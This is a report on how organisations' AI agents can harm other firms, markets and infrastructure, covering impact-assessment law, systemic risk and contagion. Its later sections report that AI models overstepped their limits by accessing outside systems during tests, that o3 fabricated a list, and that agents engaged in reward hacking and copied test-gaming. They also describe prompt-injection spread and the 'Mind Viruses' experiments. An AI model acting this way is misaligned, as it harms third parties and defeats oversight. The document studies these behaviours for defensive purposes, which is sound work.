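# Assessing how an organisation's AI agents affect other organisations, markets and infrastructure

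## AI agents, impact assessment and systemic risk

Cross-institutional impact assessment is the practice of estimating, before and during use, how one organisation's AI agents affect other organisations, markets and infrastructure. Such agents can send money, place orders and answer requests from other firms. When they make mistakes or stop working, part of the harm falls on parties who had no say in building or testing them. The practice draws on environmental and data protection law, which requires those planning a project to first describe the harm it may do, and on finance, where regulators learned from the 2008 crisis that a system can be fragile even when each firm in it looks sound.

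In this report, the deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into use and is responsible for it. A counterparty is another organisation, or its agent, that the deployer's agent deals with. A spillover is any effect of one organisation's agents on another organisation, a market or infrastructure. Some spillovers are beneficial, such as when an agent pays a supplier two days early, but assessors mostly look for harmful ones.

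### What an AI agent is, and what authority adds

*Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) points out that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, provides a workable test. It defines an agent as a system built on a large language model that repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome. A program would qualify if it drafted an email, sent it, read the reply and worked out what to do next, but not if it only drafted the email on request.

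Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The harness runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions and may pause for a person's approval. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services, such as a company's files or its bank.

The loop makes agents useful, but it also lets mistakes build on one another, because each step starts from the result of the last. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the danger as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps, which is strictly the expected number of errors. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is about 18% over 20 steps and 87% over 200. These figures are not a forecast, because real errors are seldom independent and an agent that checks its results can catch some of them.

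To give an agent authority to pay, trade, order or contract, the deployer adds a credential to the scaffold, for example one that lets the agent submit payments to a bank without a person pressing a button. The deployer also lets others treat the agent's actions as the deployer's own, both legally and commercially. A supplier that receives an order ships the goods without asking whether a human approved it. It is less clear who bears the loss if the order was a mistake. Mohanty lists liability first among the unsettled questions, because no accepted framework divides responsibility among the firms that build, supply and use an agent. A wrong payment changes two organisations' accounts before anyone reads the log, unlike an error in a draft, which does harm only once somebody relies on it.

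Deployers usually limit this authority with spending caps, lists of approved payees or human sign-off above a certain sum. A cap of €5,000 per payment still allows an agent that makes 400 payments an hour to spend €2 million an hour. Caps also guard only against paying too much, so they don't protect a supplier whom the agent fails to pay.

It is hard to tell how many agents hold such authority. Mohanty describes agents already handling financial transactions and supply chains. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found that firms were more cautious in mid-2026. These firms kept their outward-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers' questions from a handbook, and rarely connected agents to one another by design. Broad authority to commit a firm's money was therefore probably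 still the exception, at least among the firms they consulted.

### Whose harm, and when

Organisations already examine their AI systems in several ways, and people often use the names for these loosely. We can distinguish them fairly well by whose harm the examiner counts and when the examination takes place.

| Practice | What it establishes | Whose harm usually counts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
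| Risk assessment | How likely something is to go wrong, and how costly it would be | The organisation's own | Before a decision, then at intervals |
| Model validation | Whether a model performs well enough for its intended use | That of the organisation relying on the model | Before use and after major changes |
| Audit | Whether the required controls exist and work | Nobody's directly; the yardstick is a rule | During use, at set times |
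| Incident investigation | What caused a particular harm | That of whoever suffered it | Afterwards |
| Impact assessment | Whom the system's use affects, and how badly | That of people or bodies outside the organisation | Before first use, with updates |

The distinction between risk assessment and impact assessment is the hardest to draw, since both consider likelihood and severity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the usual technical definition of risk as the probability of an event combined with the extent of its impact, which assessors normally express in money. This definition doesn't specify whose losses count, so a bank could include those of its customers or competitors. In practice, an organisation tends to count its own, and guidance often assumes that it will. Reid and colleagues, for instance, leave each deployer to choose its safeguards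 according to its own risk exposure, the cost and the use case. An impact assessment starts instead by listing those outside the organisation who might be harmed.

The same framework includes concepts similar to audit and investigation. Reid and colleagues use "assurance activity" for a check on whether the safeguards work, as distinct from a check on the agents, and "attribution" for tracing an outcome back to the agents and people whose actions produced it. Attribution mostly depends on keeping records when only one agent is involved, but with several, an investigator may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards. The investigator may also find no single fault in that chain, which is a reason to do some of the thinking beforehand.

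### What existing impact assessments cover

The most prominent legal requirement of this kind is the fundamental rights impact assessment in the European Union's AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* reproduces its terms, which apply only to certain deployers of "high-risk" systems: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, the deployer must describe the process it will be used in and how long and how often it will run. The deployer must also identify the categories of "natural persons and groups" likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. It must update the assessment when any of this changes and notify a public authority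 of the results.

A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a legal person such as a company, so the duty does not cover harm to a bank, a supplier or a grid operator. A deployer could still consider institutions indirectly, because their failure can harm people: if a hospital's supplier fails, patients suffer. But the deployer would have to trace that chain unprompted, and the only outside information that Article 27 directs it to use comes from the system's provider. The other institutions have no part in the assessment, although they know where they are fragile.

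Article 27 exempts the uses in point 2 of the Act's Annex III from its impact assessment. Point 2 covers safety components in critical infrastructure: road traffic, digital networks, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A fault spreads through physical connections most readily in these systems. The exemption leaves a gap in one kind of assessment, but infrastructure operators are still bound by other laws.

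Recent changes have not altered whose harm counts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, replaced two paragraphs of Article 27. The new paragraphs let deployers reuse or cross-refer to parts of a data protection assessment. The Article 27 duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's November 2026 notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft questionnaire follows the structure of the article, and the consultation is open until 15 January 2027, so a deployer or regulator could still propose a question about other institutions.

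Data protection assessments are older and narrower. EU law requires one before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines this assessment with the fundamental rights one, is a fair guide to what it contains. The data protection part covers the purpose of the processing, its legal basis, whether it is necessary and proportionate, "risks to people", and the controls that secure rights such as access and correction. Another company can appear among the actors involved in the processing, but there is no heading for harm to that company's business.

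International standards are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, calls for organisations to assess the impact of their AI systems, as the software vendor Aona notes, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how to do so. The stated focus of that guidance is individuals and societies. An assessor could reasonably interpret "societies" to cover the failure of a payment system on which a country relies. But the term does not single out other institutions, so an assessor could leave them out and still claim to have considered society.

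None of these three instruments requires effects on other institutions to be assessed in their own right. The legal trend is not uniformly towards more assessment, either. Aona also reports that a Colorado law, in effect from January 2027, replaces the state's impact assessment mandates with transparency duties.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

People looking for a legal basis for assessing wider effects will soon come across the term "systemic risk", which has different meanings in finance and in the AI Act.

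In finance, systemic risk refers to a failure that spreads. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the history of the term. A much-cited definition by the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its individual parts. The legal scholar Schwarcz put more weight on the mechanism, in which an event sets off a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The 2010 EU regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the Union's financial system, referred to a disruption that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. All three definitions concern what happens inside a system, so the same bank failure may or may not be systemic, depending on who has lent to whom at the time.

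The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models on other criteria, though these too relate to the capabilities or impact of the most advanced models.

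Suppose one hypothetical model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a few research groups use it to summarise papers. Another took 4 × 10²⁴ and runs the payment agents of forty banks. The Act's presumption applies only to the first model, but a financial supervisor would worry more about the second.

Hacker and colleagues regard this as a conceptual mistake. They argue that smaller models deep inside critical infrastructure can do systemic harm, and that decades of work on finance located the danger in interactions rather than single components. What counts as a systemic risk depends largely on how the word "specific" is read. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open text, but they think the prevailing reading is that a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it markedly worse than older models do. This excludes a danger that is high in absolute terms but much the same in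 old and new models. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act also supports this reading. The systemic risks it specifies are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The Act's approach has the advantage that a regulator can check a figure for training compute before a model has any users, while the financial definition needs a map of connections that may not exist yet. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may want a clear threshold or may wish to spare small firms, but they object that the Act presents a choice about whom to regulate as if it were a definition of the danger. That objection seems right, and the financial definition is the better one for judging spillovers, extended beyond finance to any system on which many organisations depend. Systemic risk is then the risk that a disturbance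 impairs the whole system and not just one organisation in it. Darius and colleagues use the term similarly broadly, with examples ranging from a fault in an AI-run electricity grid that blacks out a region to the slow polarisation of society by social media.

### Three routes, and a payment agent that stops

Spillovers occur in three ways. The first is contagion, where a failure spreads from one organisation to another through a direct link, such as a debt or a delivery. The second is a common dependency, where several organisations rely on the same model, supplier or service, so one fault affects them all. The third is a shared market or physical network, where agents that never deal with each other still affect one another because they move the same price or add load to the same power line.

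Suppose a food wholesaler uses an agent to check invoices and pay its 300 suppliers a total of €2 million a day. The agent stops on Monday morning. Staff get it running again on Thursday, and it clears the backlog that day.

The wholesaler's own loss is small. Monday's payments are three days late, Tuesday's two and Wednesday's one, so late-payment interest at 10% a year comes to roughly €3,300. A risk assessment that counted only the deployer's loss would rate the event as trivial. But suppliers have received €6 million late, about €20,000 each. They do eventually get the money, so their losses come from the delay. Most pay some overdraft fees, but a small dairy with €15,000 in the bank and €30,000 of wages due on Wednesday cannot pay all its staff.

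Most of the existing checks would have missed the harm to the dairy. A validator who tested the agent's invoice matching would have found no errors. An auditor might have noticed the lack of a manual fallback, but only if a rule required one. An investigator would have arrived only after payday. Article 27 does not apply, since paying a company's invoices is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, and a data protection assessment would cover the names and contact details on the invoices but not the dairy's cash.

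If the dairy now pays its feed merchant late, that is contagion. A common dependency would make the problem much worse. If the wholesaler rents its agent from a vendor that serves 200 firms of the same size, and the fault lies with the vendor, €1.2 billion in payments is late over the three days, and the dairy may be waiting for several customers at once. Its bank would probably have lent against one late payer, but many borrowers are now asking for similar loans in the same week. The problem also spreads through a shared market when firms that cannot borrow sell what they can, perhaps short-term securities, and the price falls for holders with no connection to the vendor.

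An outage that affects one wholesaler is not systemic, even if the dairy closes for good, because the harm, though serious, stays local. If it affects 200 firms, whether it is systemic depends on their share of the region's trade payments and on whether the banks can cover the three-day gap. On the prevailing reading of the AI Act, the outage would not be a systemic risk however many firms went unpaid, because an outage can affect an old model as easily as a new one. An assessor most needs to find out how many other firms rent the same agent, which the wholesaler cannot learn from its own records.

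## Why checking each organisation's agents separately can miss harm to others

A validator, an auditor and an investigator could each do their work properly and still miss the dairy that the wholesaler's agent failed to pay. The case for making deployers look outwards as well rests on four premises:

1. Agents can fail in combination in ways that none of them shows alone.
2. Part of the harm falls on outsiders, so the deployer has little reason to look for it.
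3. The deployer has information about that harm which outsiders lack.
4. The deployer's findings can change what it deploys.

All four can be disputed. The second and fourth are also in tension, because a firm with little reason to look for other people's losses also has little reason to act on them.

### Sound parts, faulty whole

Reid and colleagues wrote their framework at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The framework became the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute in August 2026. The first premise is that a system made up of individually safe agents "is not necessarily a safe and reliable system", as the Gradient Institute writes in *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*.

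Separate checks can miss harm partly because a tester can try an agent on only some inputs and cannot be certain how it will handle the rest. Once the agent is in use, many of its inputs come from other organisations' agents, which those organisations change without telling anyone. More varied tests would reduce this problem, but they would do little about errors that arise from how two agents interact when each does what its owner intended.

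Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an order for coffee. A buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent a record with three fields: the item (coffee), the quantity (18) and the delivery date (03-07-2026). The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March. The supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. A tester who examined either agent alone would find no fault, yet the buyer receives far too much coffee, almost four months late.

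Software had this problem long before AI, and a shared list of definitions would have prevented the mistake in this order. But a clerk might have phoned to ask about the 18 crates, whereas two agents can commit both firms within seconds. Reid and colleagues point out that neither firm can then reverse the commitment alone. It needs the other's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the courts, all of which work at human speed.

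When agents work together, they can also make one agent's error worse. AI Digest, a non-profit project, runs a public experiment called the AI Village, where agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with its name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't there. A good test of o3 alone might have caught its habit of making things up, but it would not have shown that the other agents would build on the invention.

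Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and others in which miscoordination between agents caused roughly a third of the failures in multi-agent systems. That is a large share, but the other two-thirds had other causes, so checking agents separately remains worthwhile. The agents in such systems also usually have a common designer. Agents from firms that have never communicated could coordinate worse, though the firms may also give them less to do together. The first premise is therefore well supported as a claim that such failures can happen, but there is much less evidence of how often they do.

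### How much freedom agents have so far

One objection is that few agents yet have enough freedom to harm anyone outside their own organisation. The best evidence comes from finance, in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which covered agents in detail.

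Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of use, so the figures on autonomy overlap. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of firms and carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%. They had "conditional autonomy" at 22%, meaning a person had to approve certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

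No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which include some of the firms whose mistakes would matter most, do not let AI decide trades by itself.

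These figures are limited because firms described their own systems, and those that finished a long questionnaire about AI may differ from those that didn't. The figures also don't account for the size of each firm. Still, the objection is partly right. A firm whose agents only help its staff write software has little to gain from a full study of its effects on other institutions, and a short screening should be enough.

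The objection is wrong to treat autonomy as the measure of danger. The wholesaler's agent paid approved invoices under fixed rules, so it would be among the 46%, but it still harmed suppliers when it stopped. The more routine a task is, the more likely others are to rely on it.

Firms also depend on outside suppliers far more than they let AI systems act autonomously. A firm can keep a person in charge of every decision and still be unable to work when its supplier fails. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those rated highly material to the business, up from 35%. The regulators warned that the mix of respondents had changed between surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The three largest providers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood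 their suppliers' systems in depth, as 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

Deployers also do not fully control the pace. A firm may build a service for human customers and find that some of them send agents. Reid and colleagues warn that this brings an independently governed agent into a system that the firm believed it controlled. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA's review of the longer-term effects of AI on financial services, Mills argues that risks shift from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending to acting. Mills admits that nobody knows how far this will go.

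### Who pays for the harm

The second premise concerns incentives. Let A be the deployer's own loss from a failure, B the loss to everyone else, and p the chance of the failure in a year. Let λ (lambda) be the share of B that the deployer expects to pay through lawsuits, contract penalties or lost business. A safeguard that would prevent the failure is worth p(A + λB) a year to the deployer, but p(A + B) a year to everyone together, including the deployer.

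The wholesaler's own loss from its three-day outage was about €3,300. Suppose its 300 suppliers lose €150,000 in total, an average of €500 each, after counting the interest they receive. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of such an outage each year, and that a manual fallback costing €5,000 a year would prevent the losses. If the wholesaler bears none of the suppliers' losses (λ = 0), the fallback saves it only €330 a year, so it won't buy one. Counting the suppliers, the saving is €15,330 a year, about three times the cost. The fallback would be worthwhile for the wholesaler only if it expected to bear at least about 31% of the suppliers' losses.

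Liability, insurance and reputation could raise λ. If they raised it to 1, deployers would look for harm to others as carefully as for harm to themselves, and the second premise would be false.

Liability works best when one identifiable victim suffers a large loss. In the wholesaler's case, few suppliers would sue over €500. The dairy then pays its feed merchant late, but the merchant has no contract with the wholesaler, and many legal systems make it hard to recover a purely financial loss from a stranger. Suppliers with bargaining power could negotiate penalties for late payment in advance, but a small dairy selling to a large wholesaler probably has little such power.

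American lawmakers have proposed two bills, neither of which is law, that would strengthen liability, but mainly for those who build AI. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of the first, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November 2026. It included mandatory incident reporting and civil penalties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the second bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it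 easier for outsiders to sue AI developers.

The SAFE AI Act targets developers of the most advanced models, so it would give them a strong reason to consider harm to outsiders. It would have less effect on the wholesaler, which only uses an agent, or on a vendor that builds an agent on somebody else's model. It is also unclear whether a court would count an agent stopping as an "unintended action".

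Even under a perfect liability rule, a firm that must pay for harm to others would need to estimate that harm before deciding how much to spend on preventing it. But liability can also discourage assessment, because a written assessment can become evidence against the firm that wrote it, and a cautious lawyer might advise against making one. Legislators could respond by protecting assessments made in good faith, or by allowing courts to count the lack of one as negligence.

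Insurance mostly passes on the incentives that liability creates. A liability insurer pays claims that its client would otherwise have to pay, so it bases the premium on the client's share of the harm rather than the whole of B. It can still demand safeguards, and because it has many clients, it might notice that forty of them rent the same agent. That information would be valuable, but the insurer may respond by excluding failures of the shared agent from cover, since it cannot easily pay forty large claims in one week out of a year's premiums. The dairy could insure itself against late payment, but then the dairy would bear the cost and the wholesaler would have no more reason than before to buy a fallback.

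An incident can damage a firm's reputation only if people find out about it. Reid and colleagues observe that public databases record AI incidents only after they become public, and that worries about reputation discourage firms from reporting the rest. Fear of bad publicity can therefore encourage firms to keep quiet about incidents as well as to be careful.

### When laboratories' tests reached other organisations

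In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which outsiders had been exposed to a risk without knowing it. The first became public on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026).

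The disclosure led OpenAI's competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test instructions had described a simulation with no internet connection, but the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner in building the tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) adds that two of the three organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

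The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the models did. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a fourth incident, from January, that this first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident during its testing of an Anthropic model.

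These were tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards it applies to released versions, so they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary payment or purchasing agent would do such a thing. They are much better evidence for the second and third premises. Two organisations had not noticed what happened, so they could not have sued, claimed on insurance or complained to the press, while Anthropic had a record of every step.

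They also lend some support to the fourth premise, because Anthropic suspended all tests of this kind that might reach the public internet. But it did so at least six months after the January incident, and only once a competitor's disclosure had prompted the search. Asking beforehand whose systems a model could reach if the isolation failed might have led an assessor to have the connection checked.

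### What a deployer can know and change

Anthropic could examine everything its models had done because it held the records. Most deployers know less once their agents deal with other firms' agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents in the system share. The tiers roughly indicate how far the third and fourth premises hold.

| Tier | What the deployer can know | What the deployer can change |
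|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The settings, permissions and records of all the agents | Any part of the system |
| Federated governance: several organisations share agreed rules | Its own agents, and whatever the rules oblige others to disclose | Its own agents; the rules only with other parties' consent |
| Open environment: nobody governs the whole | Its own agents, and what it can verify about others | What its agents are exposed to, including whether they take part |

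Under singular governance, a deployer can test the whole system before using it. It can make one agent unavailable, delay the answers of another and see whether the rest recover. It can also narrow agents' permissions, stop them or require them to pass information in fixed formats. Reid and colleagues still place a firm in this tier if it rents an agent from a vendor, because they treat the two as jointly deploying one agent.

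Reid and colleagues sort systems by who governs the agents, not by who suffers when they fail, so a system in this tier can still harm outsiders. The wholesaler's payment agent falls under singular governance, yet it left the dairy short of cash. This harm is easy to examine because the wholesaler controls the agent. The wholesaler's staff could switch off a test copy, list the payments that failed to go out and see that suppliers would be short €2 million a day.

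Federated governance covers marketplaces, trading partnerships and other settings with common rules. Either the participants agree the rules or one party, such as the owner of a marketplace, sets them for everyone. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators, because both follow an international framework. In mid-2026, many of these dealings still had an agent on only one side. Walmart used agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, and freight companies used agents from HappyRobot to bargain over rates, but the other side was usually a person.

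A deployer cannot inspect its counterparties' agents, and each firm's records cover only its own systems. The deployer may not even learn that a counterparty uses the same model unless the rules require disclosure. It can still require a person to approve any large or irreversible commitment, and it can limit what its agents can do if somebody tampers with them. Other remedies need the agreement of other firms. These include common definitions, a period in which either side may cancel, and joint evaluation, where several firms test their agents together. A large bank may be able to obtain such terms, but a small seller on a large marketplace usually has to accept the marketplace's terms or leave.

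In an open environment, agents meet over public infrastructure without shared rules. Reid and colleagues recommend that deployers start from distrust, and contain and check each interaction. The risk is visible on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where the researchers Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to slip instructions to other agents. A deployer can decide what its agents may read and do there, or keep them out. It can also adopt voluntary standards, though these bind only those who choose to follow them. It cannot practically list everyone its agents might affect, so an assessment in this tier is much more reliable for setting limits on the agents' behaviour than for estimating harm.

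### Partial knowledge and partial power

The tiers support the objection that a deployer cannot see how its counterparties operate. But an assessor can often manage without knowing how another firm's agent works. The wholesaler can estimate the harm from a payment outage by checking its own accounts for how much it pays, to whom and when, and by asking suppliers how long they can wait. Some will refuse to answer, or exaggerate in the hope of faster payment. Even rough answers from the twenty smallest suppliers would probably have identified the dairy.

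A deployer can also set conditions on who connects to its systems. The Mills Review notes that some financial firms may let customers' agents deal directly with their systems, which makes it more important to manage the terms of connection, CIO Dive reports. A bank could, for example, require an outside agent to identify its owner and give a contact who can stop it. But the bank can't learn this way how its counterparties' troubles would spread to firms it has never dealt with, or how many others depend on the same vendor. The third premise is therefore true for organisations that connect directly to the deployer, but becomes steadily weaker for those further removed.

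The remaining objection is that only an authority can act on system-wide findings, and some findings are indeed of little use to a single firm. If a vendor's fault delays €1.2 billion in payments from 200 wholesalers, one wholesaler with a manual fallback reduces the total by €6 million, or half a percent, and pays for the fallback while its competitors do not. Central banks can consider many firms at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did so in November 2026, when it examined how agents at different institutions might react to similar information.

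That half a percent would still have allowed the dairy to pay its staff if the wholesaler had been its only late customer. Before an authority can act on the other 99.5%, it has to know who uses the vendor, how much money passes through the vendor's agents and which firms have a fallback, and deployers hold much of that information. Their findings are therefore still worth producing, and the objection is a good reason to pass them on.

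It is harder to tell whether deployers would act on what they find. Reid and colleagues report that many agent projects never get beyond the experimental stage because a firm's risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot predict. Firms usually respond by narrowing what the agent may do until it fits an ordinary risk assessment. Assessments can therefore change what firms deploy, as the fourth premise requires. But those assessors were mostly protecting their own firms. Even if the wholesaler knew about the effect on the dairy, it could still decline to spend €5,000 to save itself €330.

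Sometimes a firm fails to protect others only because it doesn't know about the risk, and the remedy costs almost nothing. The wholesaler could warn its suppliers that an outage might delay payment by three days, so that the dairy could arrange an overdraft before it needed one. It could also tell its staff to manually pay the suppliers least able to wait first. When safeguards cost more, the deployer needs a reason to adopt them, such as a large customer's contract, a marketplace's rules or a legal duty. The four premises therefore support assessments required by someone outside the firm more strongly than voluntary ones.

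## How failures spread from one organisation to another

The dairy's late payment to its feed merchant was a case of contagion, the spread of a failure from one organisation to another along a direct link. Here, an organisation fails when its output stops, comes late or is wrong. A direct link is anything that carries something from one organisation to the other, such as a debt, a delivery, a message or access to a computer system.

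An assessor can check for contagion by asking whether the second organisation would still have failed if the first had worked properly and nothing else had changed. If a dairy would have paid its feed merchant had it received the money it was owed, the merchant's loss is contagion. The test excludes failures caused by a common dependency. When several firms rent the same faulty agent, repairing one firm would not restart the others. Losses through market prices don't count either, because they don't pass through a direct link between the organisations.

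Research on financial contagion has mostly dealt with shortfalls of money. Agents also pass on information, such as orders, stock figures and ways of doing a job. Unlike a firm's money, information isn't used up when it is passed on, so an agent can send the same false figure to a thousand recipients.

### Misread orders and false figures

The simplest case is the misread coffee order, in which the supplier's agent read bags as crates and March as July. If a crate holds 12 bags at €15 each, the supplier bills the buyer €3,240 instead of the €270 it expected. If the buyer had promised the coffee to ten offices in March, those offices go without it too, although none of them took part in the exchange of messages.

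To prevent muddled messages between agents, Reid and colleagues recommend forms with fixed fields, which work well when information is missing. In one of their examples, a company's chatbot asks a booking agent in plain text for a trip to Sydney, and the booking agent fills the gaps with the wrong departure airport and a business-class seat. On a form, the empty airport field would have made the agent stop and ask. But the coffee order was already a form with every field filled in, so the shared definitions have to cover even ordinary words such as "deadline" and "authorised".

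Agents can also come to understand the same words differently over many exchanges. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "semantic drift". The paper classifies risks but reports no experiments, so it does not estimate how quickly this might happen between two firms.

An agent can also read a message correctly and still go wrong because the message is false. The invented contact list in the AI Village spread this way among agents built on several companies' models. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak in which one agent planned a piece of work, a second carried it out and a third criticised it. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

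Errors are probably harder to correct when they spread between organisations, because the recipient can't see the evidence behind a figure. Suppose a cheesemaker's agent reports 5,000 cheeses in stock when there are only 500. The wholesaler's agent promises 3,000 of them to supermarkets, whose agents then cancel their orders elsewhere. Each organisation's log covers only its own part, so nobody sees the whole path. A label stating who produced the stock figure and whether it was counted or estimated would help the wholesaler decide how far to rely on it.

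### Relayed instructions

A language model takes in data and instructions as the same kind of text, so a forum post or an invoice can contain a command that an agent carries out when it reads it. If the command also makes the agent pass it on, it can spread. Reid and colleagues report that Lee and Tiwari named this "prompt infection" in 2024. For example, a market-research agent might read a post that tells it to send its login details to some address and repeat the post to every agent it works with. Each organisation along the way would notice only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to an outside service.

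People are already trying to make agents obey instructions in posts on Moltbook, the social platform for agents. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor, but this count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. The platform also let anyone edit existing posts, so a post could become dangerous after passing a safety check.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take up such messages. The researchers studied ideas that make an agent pass them on, in teams of six agents sharing a coding project. One agent in each team started with a prompt urging it to spread an idea. The researchers had used another model to refine this prompt over several generations until it spread well. They counted an agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file at the end.

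Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold in agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in those built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a short warning in their instructions were almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

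The researchers also tested an arrangement closer to that of most firms, where outsiders can reach only a few agents. The first agent could contact just one other, which had to pass the idea to the rest. Infection rates were low, mainly because the idea failed to spread at the second step. This is reassuring, but the researchers had refined their prompts for teams in which every agent could contact every other. An attacker could refine a prompt to spread through two steps.

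### Copied behaviour

An agent can pick up another agent's bad behaviour even if nobody tells it to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the designs and predictions in writing beforehand. The experiments used six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round it took part in, so there were fewer separate agents.

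Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

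Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, where a shared record showed everyone's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

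Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents.

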